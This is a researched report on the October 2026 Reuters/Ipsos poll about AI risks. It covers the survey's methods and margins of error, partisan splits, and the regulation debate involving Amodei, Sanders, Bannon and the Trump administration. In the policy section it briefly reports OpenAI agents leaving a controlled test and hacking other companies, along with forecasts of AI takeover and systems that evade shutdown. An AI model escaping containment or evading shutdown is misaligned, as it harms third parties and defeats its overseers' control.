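# The October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI risks, the Trump administration and Congress

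## How the poll was taken and what was happening at the time

The October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) was a national online survey of US adults. The polling company Ipsos conducted it for the news agency Reuters over six days ending on Monday 5 October. Among registered voters, 57% said President Donald Trump's administration had not taken the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Reuters published the figures on 7 October, just under four weeks before the midterm elections, which decide who controls Congress.

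### The survey and its dates

Ipsos, a market research company based in Paris, conducts polls of two sizes for Reuters. The small ones take a few days. For example, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,215 adults from 21 to 24 August. The large ones run from a Wednesday to the following Monday and reach about 4,500 adults.

Reuters' *Trump approval at record low; Hispanic voters sour on Republicans* (2026), published on the evening the October poll closed, describes a six-day poll completed that Monday. Geo News' *Trump's 32% approval rating stays at record low* (2026), a longer copy of the same dispatch, adds that 4,506 US adults took part and that the margin of error, the allowance for chance in who was sampled, was about two percentage points. Both cover Trump's popularity and the coming election. The AI results followed two days later. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Chinese-language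 summary of those results, also describes a six-day poll that ended that Monday.

Ipsos is unlikely to have run two national surveys of the same length for the same client, ending on the same day, so the AI questions almost certainly went to those 4,506 people. Counting back six days puts the first interviews on Wednesday 30 September. The June poll also had a staggered release. Ipsos (2026) marked several of its questions as held for future release, and two days after that poll closed, The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), a separate Reuters story on AI and jobs, gave the same count of 4,531 adults.

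Pollsters publish a survey's question wording, dates, sample size and overall results in a document called a topline. A search for the October topline found none, and the most important missing detail is the question wording. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports the share who believed the administration "had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all", which suggests that Ipsos offered those as two answers and Reuters added them together. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes the opening sentence of the Reuters dispatch, which is also a paraphrase. Neither article gives the exact question, the other answer options or the share who did not know.

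The order of the questions is also unknown. In the June topline, the question on Trump's job performance comes right after the one on voter registration, and Ipsos (2026) used the same order in the poll of 29 July to 3 August. If the October poll used that order too, respondents rated Trump's overall job performance before they were asked about his record on AI.

The earlier large polls are a good guide to everything else, because the design barely changes from one to the next. The first in the table is from April, when Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,557 adults.

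| Interviews (2026) | Adults | Registered voters | Margin, all adults | Margin, registered voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 April | 4,557 | not found | ±1.5 | not found |
| 3–8 June | 4,531 | 3,578 | ±1.5 | ±1.7 |
| 29 July–3 August | 4,505 | 3,542 | ±1.5 | ±1.7 |
| 30 September (inferred)–5 October | 4,506 | not found | about ±2 | not found |

### How KnowledgePanel works

Ipsos drew the samples for all three earlier polls from KnowledgePanel, its standing online panel, and nothing suggests that it used a different source in October. Ipsos selects the panel's members, and people cannot sign themselves up. The fullest public account of how it selects them is in *Ipsos KnowledgePanel® and 5K Omnibus Methodology*, which The Pew Charitable Trusts, a US non-profit organisation, issued for a survey it had commissioned in October 2025.

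Ipsos recruits panel members using the US Postal Service's file of delivery addresses. It groups the addresses by location and by what it knows about the households, then samples at random within each group. It sends the chosen households an invitation letter, a reminder postcard and another letter. It also calls households that have not replied if it can match a telephone number to the address. A household can join by mail, through a free phone number or online. If a household has no internet connection, Ipsos supplies a device and pays for the service so that the panel includes people who are not already online. New members fill in a profile, which Ipsos later uses for sampling and weighting.

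For each survey, Ipsos draws a sample from the panel. It first compares the panel's active members with census data for the country and gives each member a weight that would correct for the differences. The weight determines the member's chance of selection, so people from groups underrepresented in the panel are more likely to be invited. This makes the invited sample close to the population.

Panel members answer a web questionnaire, which they open from a link in an email. Reminders typically go out after three days, about halfway through a six-day poll. Members complete two or three surveys a month on average, in return for raffle entries and small prizes. In the October 2025 survey, Ipsos invited 7,730 members and 5,357 finished, a completion rate of 69%. That is high for a modern poll, but the rate covers only people who had already joined the panel and leaves out households that did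 not respond to the letters inviting them to join.

Finally, Ipsos weights the answers using a procedure called raking. It adjusts the respondents' weights until the sample matches the population on one characteristic, then does the same for the next. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the previous match, so the process repeats until the sample matches on all of them. In the July–August poll, the characteristics were gender by age, race and ethnicity, education, household income, region by metropolitan status, party identification and vote in the 2024 presidential election. The demographic targets came from the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey and the party targets from NPORS, an annual reference survey.

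Without the two political targets, every figure critical of Trump would be higher in a week when Democrats were more willing than Republicans to answer surveys. The targets do not correct for differences between the Republicans who answer and those who don't.

### Registered voters and party columns

The headline figures are based on registered voters, whom Ipsos identifies by asking, "Are you currently registered to vote at your current address, or not?" In the July–August poll, 74% of adults said yes after weighting, 22% said no and 4% were not sure. Only those who say yes are counted as registered voters, so someone who moved in the summer and is still on the roll at the old address should, strictly, answer no and be excluded. Other pollsters start from the voter rolls. For a poll later in October, Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) describes a telephone sample drawn from a commercial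 database of registered voters, with a further check on registration in the interview.

Registered voters made up about 79% of the people interviewed in both the June and the July–August polls. If the share was the same in October, that poll included about 3,550 registered voters, and the 57% and 54% are probably percentages of that group.

Registered voters are a narrower group than all adults but a wider one than likely voters, the people a pollster expects to cast a ballot. In a poll that Ipsos (2026) conducted for the Washington Post and ABC News from 9 to 13 October, using the same panel, 63% of registered voters said they were absolutely certain to vote and another 2% said they had already voted. The AI figures therefore include many people who may not have voted on 3 November.

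Ipsos includes simple crosstabs, tables that split a poll's answers by group, in its toplines, with columns for Republicans, Democrats and independents beside the total. The Republican column in the July–August poll covered 1,475 adults, of whom 86% were registered to vote, so it describes all Republican adults, not just registered voters. News accounts of the October poll give party splits without making clear whether they cover all adults or only registered voters. The difference in the answers is probably small, but counting only registered voters would widen the margin of error for each party from about 2.6 or 2.7 points to about 3.

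### The margin of error

The usual formula, with a correction for weighting, is:

MOE = z × √( deff × p × (1 − p) / n )

Here n is the number of people interviewed and p is the share who gave a certain answer, written as a decimal. Pollsters who quote one margin for a whole survey set p to 0.5 because that gives the largest margin. The multiplier z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for the usual 95%. At that level, if Ipsos repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95 in 100 results would fall within the margin of the figure it would get by interviewing everyone.

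The remaining symbol, deff, is the design effect. Weighting makes some people count for more than others, so the result depends more on who those people happen to be. The design effect measures the resulting loss of precision. It is the variance of the estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have, so a value of 1 means no loss.

The July–August poll had a design effect of 1.07, which gives margins of error of 1.5 points for its 4,505 adults and 1.7 for its 3,542 registered voters, the same figures Ipsos published. If the October poll had the same design effect, its margins would be 1.5 points for the 4,506 adults and 1.7 for the roughly 3,550 registered voters. The "about two" in the news story is probably rounded, since Reuters also reported two points in June, when Ipsos had published 1.5. A margin of 1.7 points puts the 57% between about 55.3%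 and 58.7% and the 54% between about 52.3% and 55.7%, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain either majority.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll's design effect of 1.07 is very low because the sample already resembled the country before weighting. Marist Poll interviewed 1,289 registered voters by telephone, text message and web, with a design effect of 1.82 and a margin of error of 3.7 points. With no design effect, the margin would have been 2.7 points. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise, which is about 700 people for Marist and about 4,200 for the full Reuters/Ipsos sample.

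The margin of error for a gap between two groups, or between two polls, is wider than the margin for either figure alone. For independent samples, it is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. That gives about 3.7 points for a gap between Democrats (±2.7) and Republicans (±2.6), and for a change among registered voters between one of the small polls (±3.3) and a large one (±1.7). The formula does not apply to the gap between the 57% and the 54%, because the same people answered both questions. Calculating that margin would require a crosstab of the two questions.

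All of this covers only sampling error. Ipsos warned in a note to the Washington Post and ABC News poll that "sampling error is not the only cause of differences in polls". People who distrust technology may be less willing to join an online panel, even with a free device. If so, the poll understates worry about AI, and weighting by age, education and party would correct this only partly, because there is no census of attitudes to AI to weight to. The July–August poll was in English only, whereas Marist Poll also offered Spanish, so the Reuters/Ipsos series probably misses some Hispanic voters. Weighting can compensate only by counting English-speaking Hispanic voters more heavily. The formula also leaves out the effects of question wording and order, which a larger sample would not reduce.

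### What respondents had been hearing

AI was in the news for alarming reasons that autumn. 商傳媒 lists malfunctioning AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), hacks of company computer systems, researchers' warnings of a threat to humanity's existence, and data centres' electricity use. But according to Geo News' copy of the dispatch, voters' main concern was the cost of living, after a war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices.

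The interviews seem to have begun the day after Trump met AI executives at the White House. It is hard to tell whether the meeting affected people's answers. The previous Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI, nine or ten days earlier, cannot be used as a baseline because its headline finding was about AI companies rather than the government.

- September: Leaders of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump resisted on the ground that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported for the Associated Press. He also wrote on his social network that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
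- 20 September: The previous Reuters/Ipsos poll closed after four days. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported two days later that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.
- 29 September: Trump met AI executives at the White House and held a press briefing with them outside the West Wing. That week he said that several leading developers had accepted voluntary safety principles.
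- 30 September: Interviews for the October poll apparently began.
- 5 October: Interviews ended, and Reuters published the results on Trump's approval the same day.
- 7 October: Reuters published the results on AI.
- 3 November: The midterm elections took place. Democrats retook Congress, as Ipsos' *9 questions companies should be asking after the midterms* (2026) notes.

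## What the poll found

Ipsos asked about the government's record, regulation, threats to American workers, data centres, military targets and loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. 商傳媒 has the fullest list of results. International Business Times has the same figures for the government, regulation and threats to workers. Dashes in the table mark missing figures.

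| View | Registered voters | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The administration has not taken AI risks seriously enough, or at all | 57% | – | – | about a third |
| Congress has not taken AI risks seriously enough, or at all | 54% | – | – | – |
| Government regulation of AI should be stricter | most | 80% | – | 61% |
| AI is a threat to American workers | 84% | – | – | – |
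| Competition from foreign workers is a threat to them | 74% | – | – | – |
| Large corporations are a threat to them | 73% | – | – | – |
| Illegal immigration is a threat to them | 60% | – | – | – |
| Worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | 62% | – | – | – |
| In favour of limits on building data centres | 56% | 69% | 55% | 43% |
| Against the government using AI to choose military targets | 57% | – | – | – |

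The overall share supporting stricter regulation is missing, but based on the party figures, it was almost certainly a large majority. Democrats and Republicans each made up roughly a third of registered voters in the summer polls. If that was also true in October, supporters in those two parties alone made up about 47% of all registered voters, and support from one in ten independents would have brought the total above half.

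Most Republicans wanted stricter regulation, fewer than half wanted limits on data centres, and only about a third faulted the administration. The first and last of these figures are 28 points apart, so at least 28% of Republicans wanted stricter rules without faulting the administration. Some of them may have thought Trump was handling the risks well, and others may have had no opinion on his record.

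The Republican figure also allows a rough estimate for everyone else. If a third of registered voters were Republicans and a third of those faulted the administration, Republicans accounted for about 11 of the 57 percentage points. The other 46 came from the remaining two-thirds of voters, so about 69% of Democrats and independents combined faulted the administration.

Democrats and Republicans differed by 26 points on data centres and 19 points on regulation, and both gaps were far larger than the sampling error for a difference between parties. Among Republicans, 43% supported limits. The other 57% were not necessarily all opposed, because they include anyone who was unsure.

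The 62% is hard to compare with earlier results. In Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 67% of adults said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would be unable to control. The lower October figure is not evidence that worry fell, because it describes registered voters and the question apparently mentioned danger to humanity, which is a stronger claim.

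### How to read combined answers

The 57% apparently combines the answers "not seriously enough" and "not at all". Sky TG24's *Trump non prende abbastanza sul serio i rischi legati all'AI?* (2026) also combines two answers, but in its Italian wording the second is that the administration had not dealt with the risks at all. This is a harsher criticism, since a government can take a problem lightly and still do something about it. The difference may only be due to translation.

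The 57% combines respondents who chose "not seriously enough" with those who chose "not at all". Without the October topline, we can't tell whether most of them thought the administration was doing something but too little, or saw no serious effort at all.

Ipsos often adds answers together like this and labels the total "Net". The August poll shows how much a net can hide. Among registered voters, Ipsos found that 37% approved of Trump's performance as president and 63% disapproved:

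| Registered voters, August 2026 | Strongly | Somewhat | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 15% | 21% | 37% |
| Disapprove | 49% | 14% | 63% |

More than three-quarters of the people who disapproved did so strongly, compared with about two-fifths of those who approved. The approval row adds up to 36 rather than the net of 37 because Ipsos rounds each figure separately and the net includes a few people who at first said they had no answer and then leaned towards approval.

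The 84% who called AI a threat to workers may also combine two answers. Pollsters often let people choose between a major threat, a minor threat and no threat, and then report the first two together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 35% called AI a major threat and 49% a minor one, while 45% called illegal immigration a major threat and 15% a minor one. AI would lead by 84% to 60%, although more people saw immigration as a major threat. The real answers may be very different, but the published totals do not rule out this pattern.

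Voters could also call all four things threats, and many must have named more than one, since the figures add up to 291%. The figures show how many people saw each one as a threat, but not which one they thought was the worst or how much any of them mattered to their vote.

### Whether 57% and 54% are clear majorities

A poll result is a clear majority if it exceeds 50% by more than the margin of error. The table applies two margins to the October results, the estimated 1.7 points and the 3.3 points from the smaller August poll of 951 registered voters.

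| Result | Range at ±1.7 points | Range at ±3.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Administration, 57% | 55.3% to 58.7% | 53.7% to 60.3% |
| Congress, 54% | 52.3% to 55.7% | 50.7% to 57.3% |

Both figures are majorities with either margin of error. The closest case is the 54% for Congress in a small poll, where the range starts at 50.7%. Because of rounding, the published 54% could be as low as 53.5%, and the range would then start at 50.2%, still a bare majority.

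If exactly half of all registered voters faulted Congress, fewer than 1 in 100 polls the size of August's would produce a result of 54% or higher. A poll as large as October's would almost never produce one.

The 54% result for Congress would not be a clear majority if the margin of error were four points, as it would be with about 640 registered voters. Many published polls are about that size or have a design effect that makes them no more precise, so the same result from one of them would be weak evidence of a majority.

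The results for each party have wider margins of error because they are based on fewer people. Assuming a margin of three points, about the margin for registered Republicans in a large poll, between 58% and 64% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, a clear majority, and between 40% and 46% wanted limits on data centres, a clear minority. Among independents, 55% wanted limits on data centres, which would still be a majority with a margin of 4.4 points, the margin for independents in the much smaller August poll.

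### The gap between the administration and Congress

The same people answered both questions, so checking the ranges around 57% and 54% for overlap would not settle whether more voters faulted the administration than Congress.

Anyone who faulted both institutions adds one person to each total, and anyone who faulted neither adds nobody to either. These people cannot create a gap. It comes entirely from voters who faulted one institution and not the other, and its margin of error depends on how many of them there were:

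Margin for the gap = 1.96 × √( deff × (b + c − (b − c)²) / n )

Here b is the share of voters who faulted only the administration and c is the share who faulted only Congress, both as decimals. The gap, b − c, is 0.03. The next table uses the October estimates of 1.07 for deff and 3,550 registered voters for n.

| Faulted only the administration | Faulted only Congress | Total who faulted just one | Margin for the gap |
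|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 3% | ±0.6 points |
| 11.5% | 8.5% | 20% | ±1.5 points |
| 21.5% | 18.5% | 40% | ±2.1 points |
| 46% | 43% | 89% | ±3.2 points |

The first and last rows show the largest and smallest possible shares of people who faulted both Congress and the administration. In the first, everyone who faulted Congress also faulted the administration. In the last, 11% faulted both, which is the minimum because 57% and 54% add up to 111%.

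A three-point gap is larger than its margin of error unless about 78% or more of voters faulted just one institution. That is very unlikely, because people who think Washington is too relaxed about AI will often blame both the White House and Congress. Rounding is a more realistic problem. The unrounded gap could be as small as two points if the results were, say, 56.5% and 54.5%. A two-point gap would exceed its margin only if fewer than about 35% of voters faulted just one institution, which also seems likely but is less certain.

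Slightly more voters probably did fault the administration than Congress, but a poll of 951 registered voters could easily have missed such a small difference. With 20% of voters faulting only one of the two, the margin of error for the gap in a poll of that size would be about 2.9 points.

The same formula applies to the list of threats to workers, assuming that Ipsos asked everyone about all four items. AI was ten points ahead of foreign workers, and the margin of error for that gap is at most about 2.2 points, however the answers overlapped, so more voters saw AI as a threat than saw foreign workers as one. The order of the next two items is uncertain because foreign workers were only one point ahead of large corporations. That lead would be reliable only if fewer than about 9% of voters answered those two questions differently.

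### Military targets since August 2025

Opposition to letting the government use AI to choose military targets rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026. Sky TG24 describes concern about AI as growing, but this is the only question for which 商傳媒 gives an earlier figure.

The earlier figure differs slightly from the original report. BusinessWorld, a Philippine newspaper that carried the Reuters story in 2025, put it at 48%. Another 24% said the government should allow this use of AI, and 28% were not sure. Those percentages are for all 4,446 adults surveyed, whereas the October figure is for registered voters.

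Reuters may have recalculated the 2025 result for registered voters, which would explain the extra point. If so, both 49% and 57% are for registered voters. The 2025 poll had a design effect of 1.11, according to Ipsos. If about 79% of its respondents were registered, as in the summer of 2026, the margin for that group was also about 1.7 points. The two polls had separate samples, so the usual formula gives a margin of about 2.4 points for the change, less than a third of the eight-point rise.

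If the 49% is not a figure for registered voters, the comparison mixes two groups, but that alone probably doesn't explain the rise. About 74% of adults were registered in the July–August 2026 poll. If opposition had stayed at 48% among all adults while reaching 57% among registered voters, only about 22% of unregistered adults could have been opposed in October. A gap that large is hard to believe, especially if registered voters were only one point above the average for all adults a year earlier.

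The wording could matter more. In 2025, the answer was that the government should "never" use AI to determine the target of a strike. 商傳媒 says only that voters in October opposed the practice. If Ipsos dropped "never" from the new question, some people who would allow rare exceptions could have been newly counted as opposed without changing their minds. Reuters' use of the old figure suggests that the two questions were at least similar.

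Ipsos also appears to have changed its weighting. In August 2025 it adjusted the sample for party identification but not for how people voted in the 2024 election. By the summer of 2026 it had added an adjustment for 2024 vote. This probably made little difference, because party and past vote are closely related.

More than a quarter of adults were unsure about AI targeting in 2025, so even if the eight-point rise in opposition is real, it could have come entirely from them rather than from former supporters. Support may also have fallen, depending on how the 43% of voters who did not oppose the practice in October split between allowing it and being unsure.

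## The case that the government is underplaying the risks

Many Americans already doubted the government's handling of AI before the alarming events of the summer. CBS News (2026) and YouGov surveyed 2,064 US adults from 13 to 15 May, and two-thirds said government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Most Democrats and independents took that view, while Republicans were divided. The result is not directly comparable with the 57% in the October poll, because CBS News asked what the government would do in future, while Reuters/Ipsos asked how seriously it had taken the risks.

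People on both the left and the right say the government underplays the risks. They include Bernie Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, an official in Trump's first term who hosts the "War Room" podcast. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have taken a similar position, as has Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They argue that AI is improving very fast, that it has already slipped out of its developers' control, that the developers themselves want rules, and that Congress has passed no general AI safety law.

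### Rapid progress and the first incidents

Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI that writes code can help build the next AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said this process had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and, if unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. If he is right, a law that takes two years to pass could come several generations of models too late.

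Amodei sees evidence that outsiders don't, but he also runs a company that benefits when people think its models are powerful. Some people outside the companies are more worried than he is. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, but adds that there are many sceptics. The models' recent results are easier to check than such forecasts. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack would need too much computing power to be practical, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group.

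In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had left a controlled test and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worried that more capable agents with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. He also said the failure was not OpenAI's alone, because similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. The incidents are well established, since the companies reported them themselves, but the damage he fears is still a forecast that depends on abilities growing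 faster than developers can correct the faults.

### Developers who ask for rules

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

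The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI supported them and said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* for starting early because a slowdown would need cooperation between companies and eventually between governments, and without groundwork it would come too late or in a much worse form.

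An AI company that slows down alone because it believes its product is dangerous loses ground to its rivals, whereas a law would slow them all at once. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee quoted by Common Dreams, said developers carry on despite the risks because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure it against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called this a substantial sacrifice because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

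By the end of November, leaders of the main developers were asking for limits in public. VandeHei and Allen list several statements from a few days around the 30th:

- Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.
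- Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

These statements came about eight weeks after the October poll, so they cannot have influenced it, but the companies' calls in September may have. Lange reported that 69% of Americans said in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll that they had followed news of those calls.

### No general AI safety law

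Congress's record is the easiest part of the argument to verify. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Even a narrower bipartisan bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, said Congress had not even passed a budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

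*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill. But *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called agreement on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year", and the House was in recess until November. By the start of December, VandeHei and Allen still could not point to any new laws.

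Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas who is working with Sanders, said advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". That is an exaggeration, since California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and evaluations of their models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The White House has also persuaded several companies to agree to voluntary principles. But the state laws mainly require disclosure, the voluntary principles have no stated penalty, and neither gives the federal government the power to stop a dangerous model.

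### A ban, approval or a slower pace

The critics agree that the government should do more, but they want very different things.

| Who | What they want | Would AI development stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a new federal agency | Yes, for advanced AI, until the agency has set rules |
| Bannon and other Trump allies | Mandatory testing and government approval | No, but developers could not release an unapproved model |
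| "Pacing the Frontier" signatories | Government help in building the tools for a slowdown | Not now |
| Amodei | Audits, outside evaluators, waiting periods and a power to block models | No, except for models the government blocks |

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, describes a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence or can overthrow governments, and on systems with dangerous abilities such as evading a shutdown. People who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Sanders was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

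Sanders argues, in part, that the companies have broken their own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and Sanders's office says none of them took meaningful steps to keep that promise. That is a little harsh on OpenAI, which had paused training in the summer, although it also released a new model, Astra, on the day Sanders announced the bill.

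Sanders has also long warned about AI's effect on jobs. In December 2025 he asked how people would feed their families or pay the rent if AI did most of the work, and complained that Congress had not seriously discussed it, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. But the measures his office listed for the September bill are all about controlling AI and don't address wages or lost jobs, so voters who see AI mainly as a threat to workers would need other legislation.

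Bannon has warned about job losses for more than a year too. In May he was among more than 60 Trump allies who signed a letter urging the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the conservative group Humans First organised it, and that the signatories compared advanced AI to nuclear systems and aviation because it could help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure. Bannon said, "we must have mandatory testing and government approval". Requiring approval goes much further than requiring tests, because it would let the government block a release as well as learn what a model can do. Even administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from approval.

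The same letter praised Trump's leadership. Its position resembles that of the Republicans in the October poll who wanted stricter regulation but did not fault the administration. Bannon spoke more harshly about the dispute itself, calling it "by far the most brutal fight in Washington" in a January interview with Mitchell (2026) for *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*.

### What Amodei proposes and rejects

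Amodei has the most detailed plan, and he has made it stricter over time. In June he wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed high safety standards, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. By November he was suggesting that it should also have the authority to block training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law:

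1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would also have to submit to testing and independent audits.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. They would check safety practices and report incidents, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a new model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one.
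5. The industry would pace its progress overall so that safety work could keep up.

He would also let states pass stronger rules in most areas, with federal law as "a floor rather than a ceiling", according to Lotz.

Amodei rejects a halt or a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In September he explained why he now supports slowing down, though he saw little sense in it in 2023. He said researchers can learn much more about controlling dangerous models from today's models than from the weaker ones of 2023, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

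Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, finds this absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to about 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 km/h after reading the second.

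Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude models once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks, which supports his point about that waiting period. But under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would probably be shorter, because a company could continue its research with older models during each wait.

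### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, says Amodei's plan is an obvious case of regulatory capture, the bending of rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. An audit or a team of evaluators costs roughly the same whether a model earns billions or almost nothing, so it is a small expense for Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business. In the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, Sacks called these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

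Anthropic does have something to gain from regulation. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued during the week of the October poll that the company needed to keep its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue kept growing at an extraordinary rate. Some people who want more regulation are also suspicious of the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and objects to letting the industry police itself.

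The usual reply is that the rules can exempt small companies. Some AI provisions apply only to firms with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In June, Anthropic proposed thresholds based on computing power, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Developers above the thresholds would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. A small firm adapting a modest model for its own use should fall well below them.

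Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether revenue limits spare them the extra costs. The exemption also creates a safety problem, because people can download some small models and customise them until few safeguards remain. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, so it wants the thresholds to depend eventually on what a model can do, which could bring in smaller companies. Sacks's objection is weak against a law that covers only today's largest developers, but it would become stronger if the law expanded to smaller ones.

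The wider case also depends less on Amodei's motives than Sacks suggests. Sanders calls the heads of AI companies "oligarchs", and Bannon signed a letter calling them unelected "elites". Neither man has an obvious interest in protecting Anthropic's market share, and Sanders's bill would hurt the largest developers most, because it would stop them from building more advanced models.

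## The administration's case for fast development and voluntary rules

Sacks's complaint about fixed costs reflects a wider view in the Trump administration that heavy regulation of AI would do the United States more harm than the gain in safety would justify. Trump acted on that view on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, when he rescinded President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on safe AI, and he has defended it ever since. But in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, his officials began to intervene in the release of individual models. Since then, the administration's conduct has not matched its arguments very well.

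### Competition with China

Trump's main argument is that the United States is in a race. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* (archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). On 29 September 2026 Trump said the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On this view, any rule that slows American developers but not Chinese ones helps China.

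Trump made the same argument on 21 May, when he withdrew an order his own officials had drafted that month. The order would reportedly have asked developers to share advanced models with the government for up to 90 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). He told reporters he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", as quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

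How much a delay would help China depends on the size of the US lead. Trump said in September that the country was "leading by a lot", and if he is right, three months of testing would not put China ahead. The delays would not simply add up either, since a company can work on its next model while the government tests the last one. The argument is more persuasive against a long halt that China did not join.

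Trump has shown little interest in getting China to join one. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. A week later Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything, "because we're leading".

### Growth, jobs and the cost of early rules

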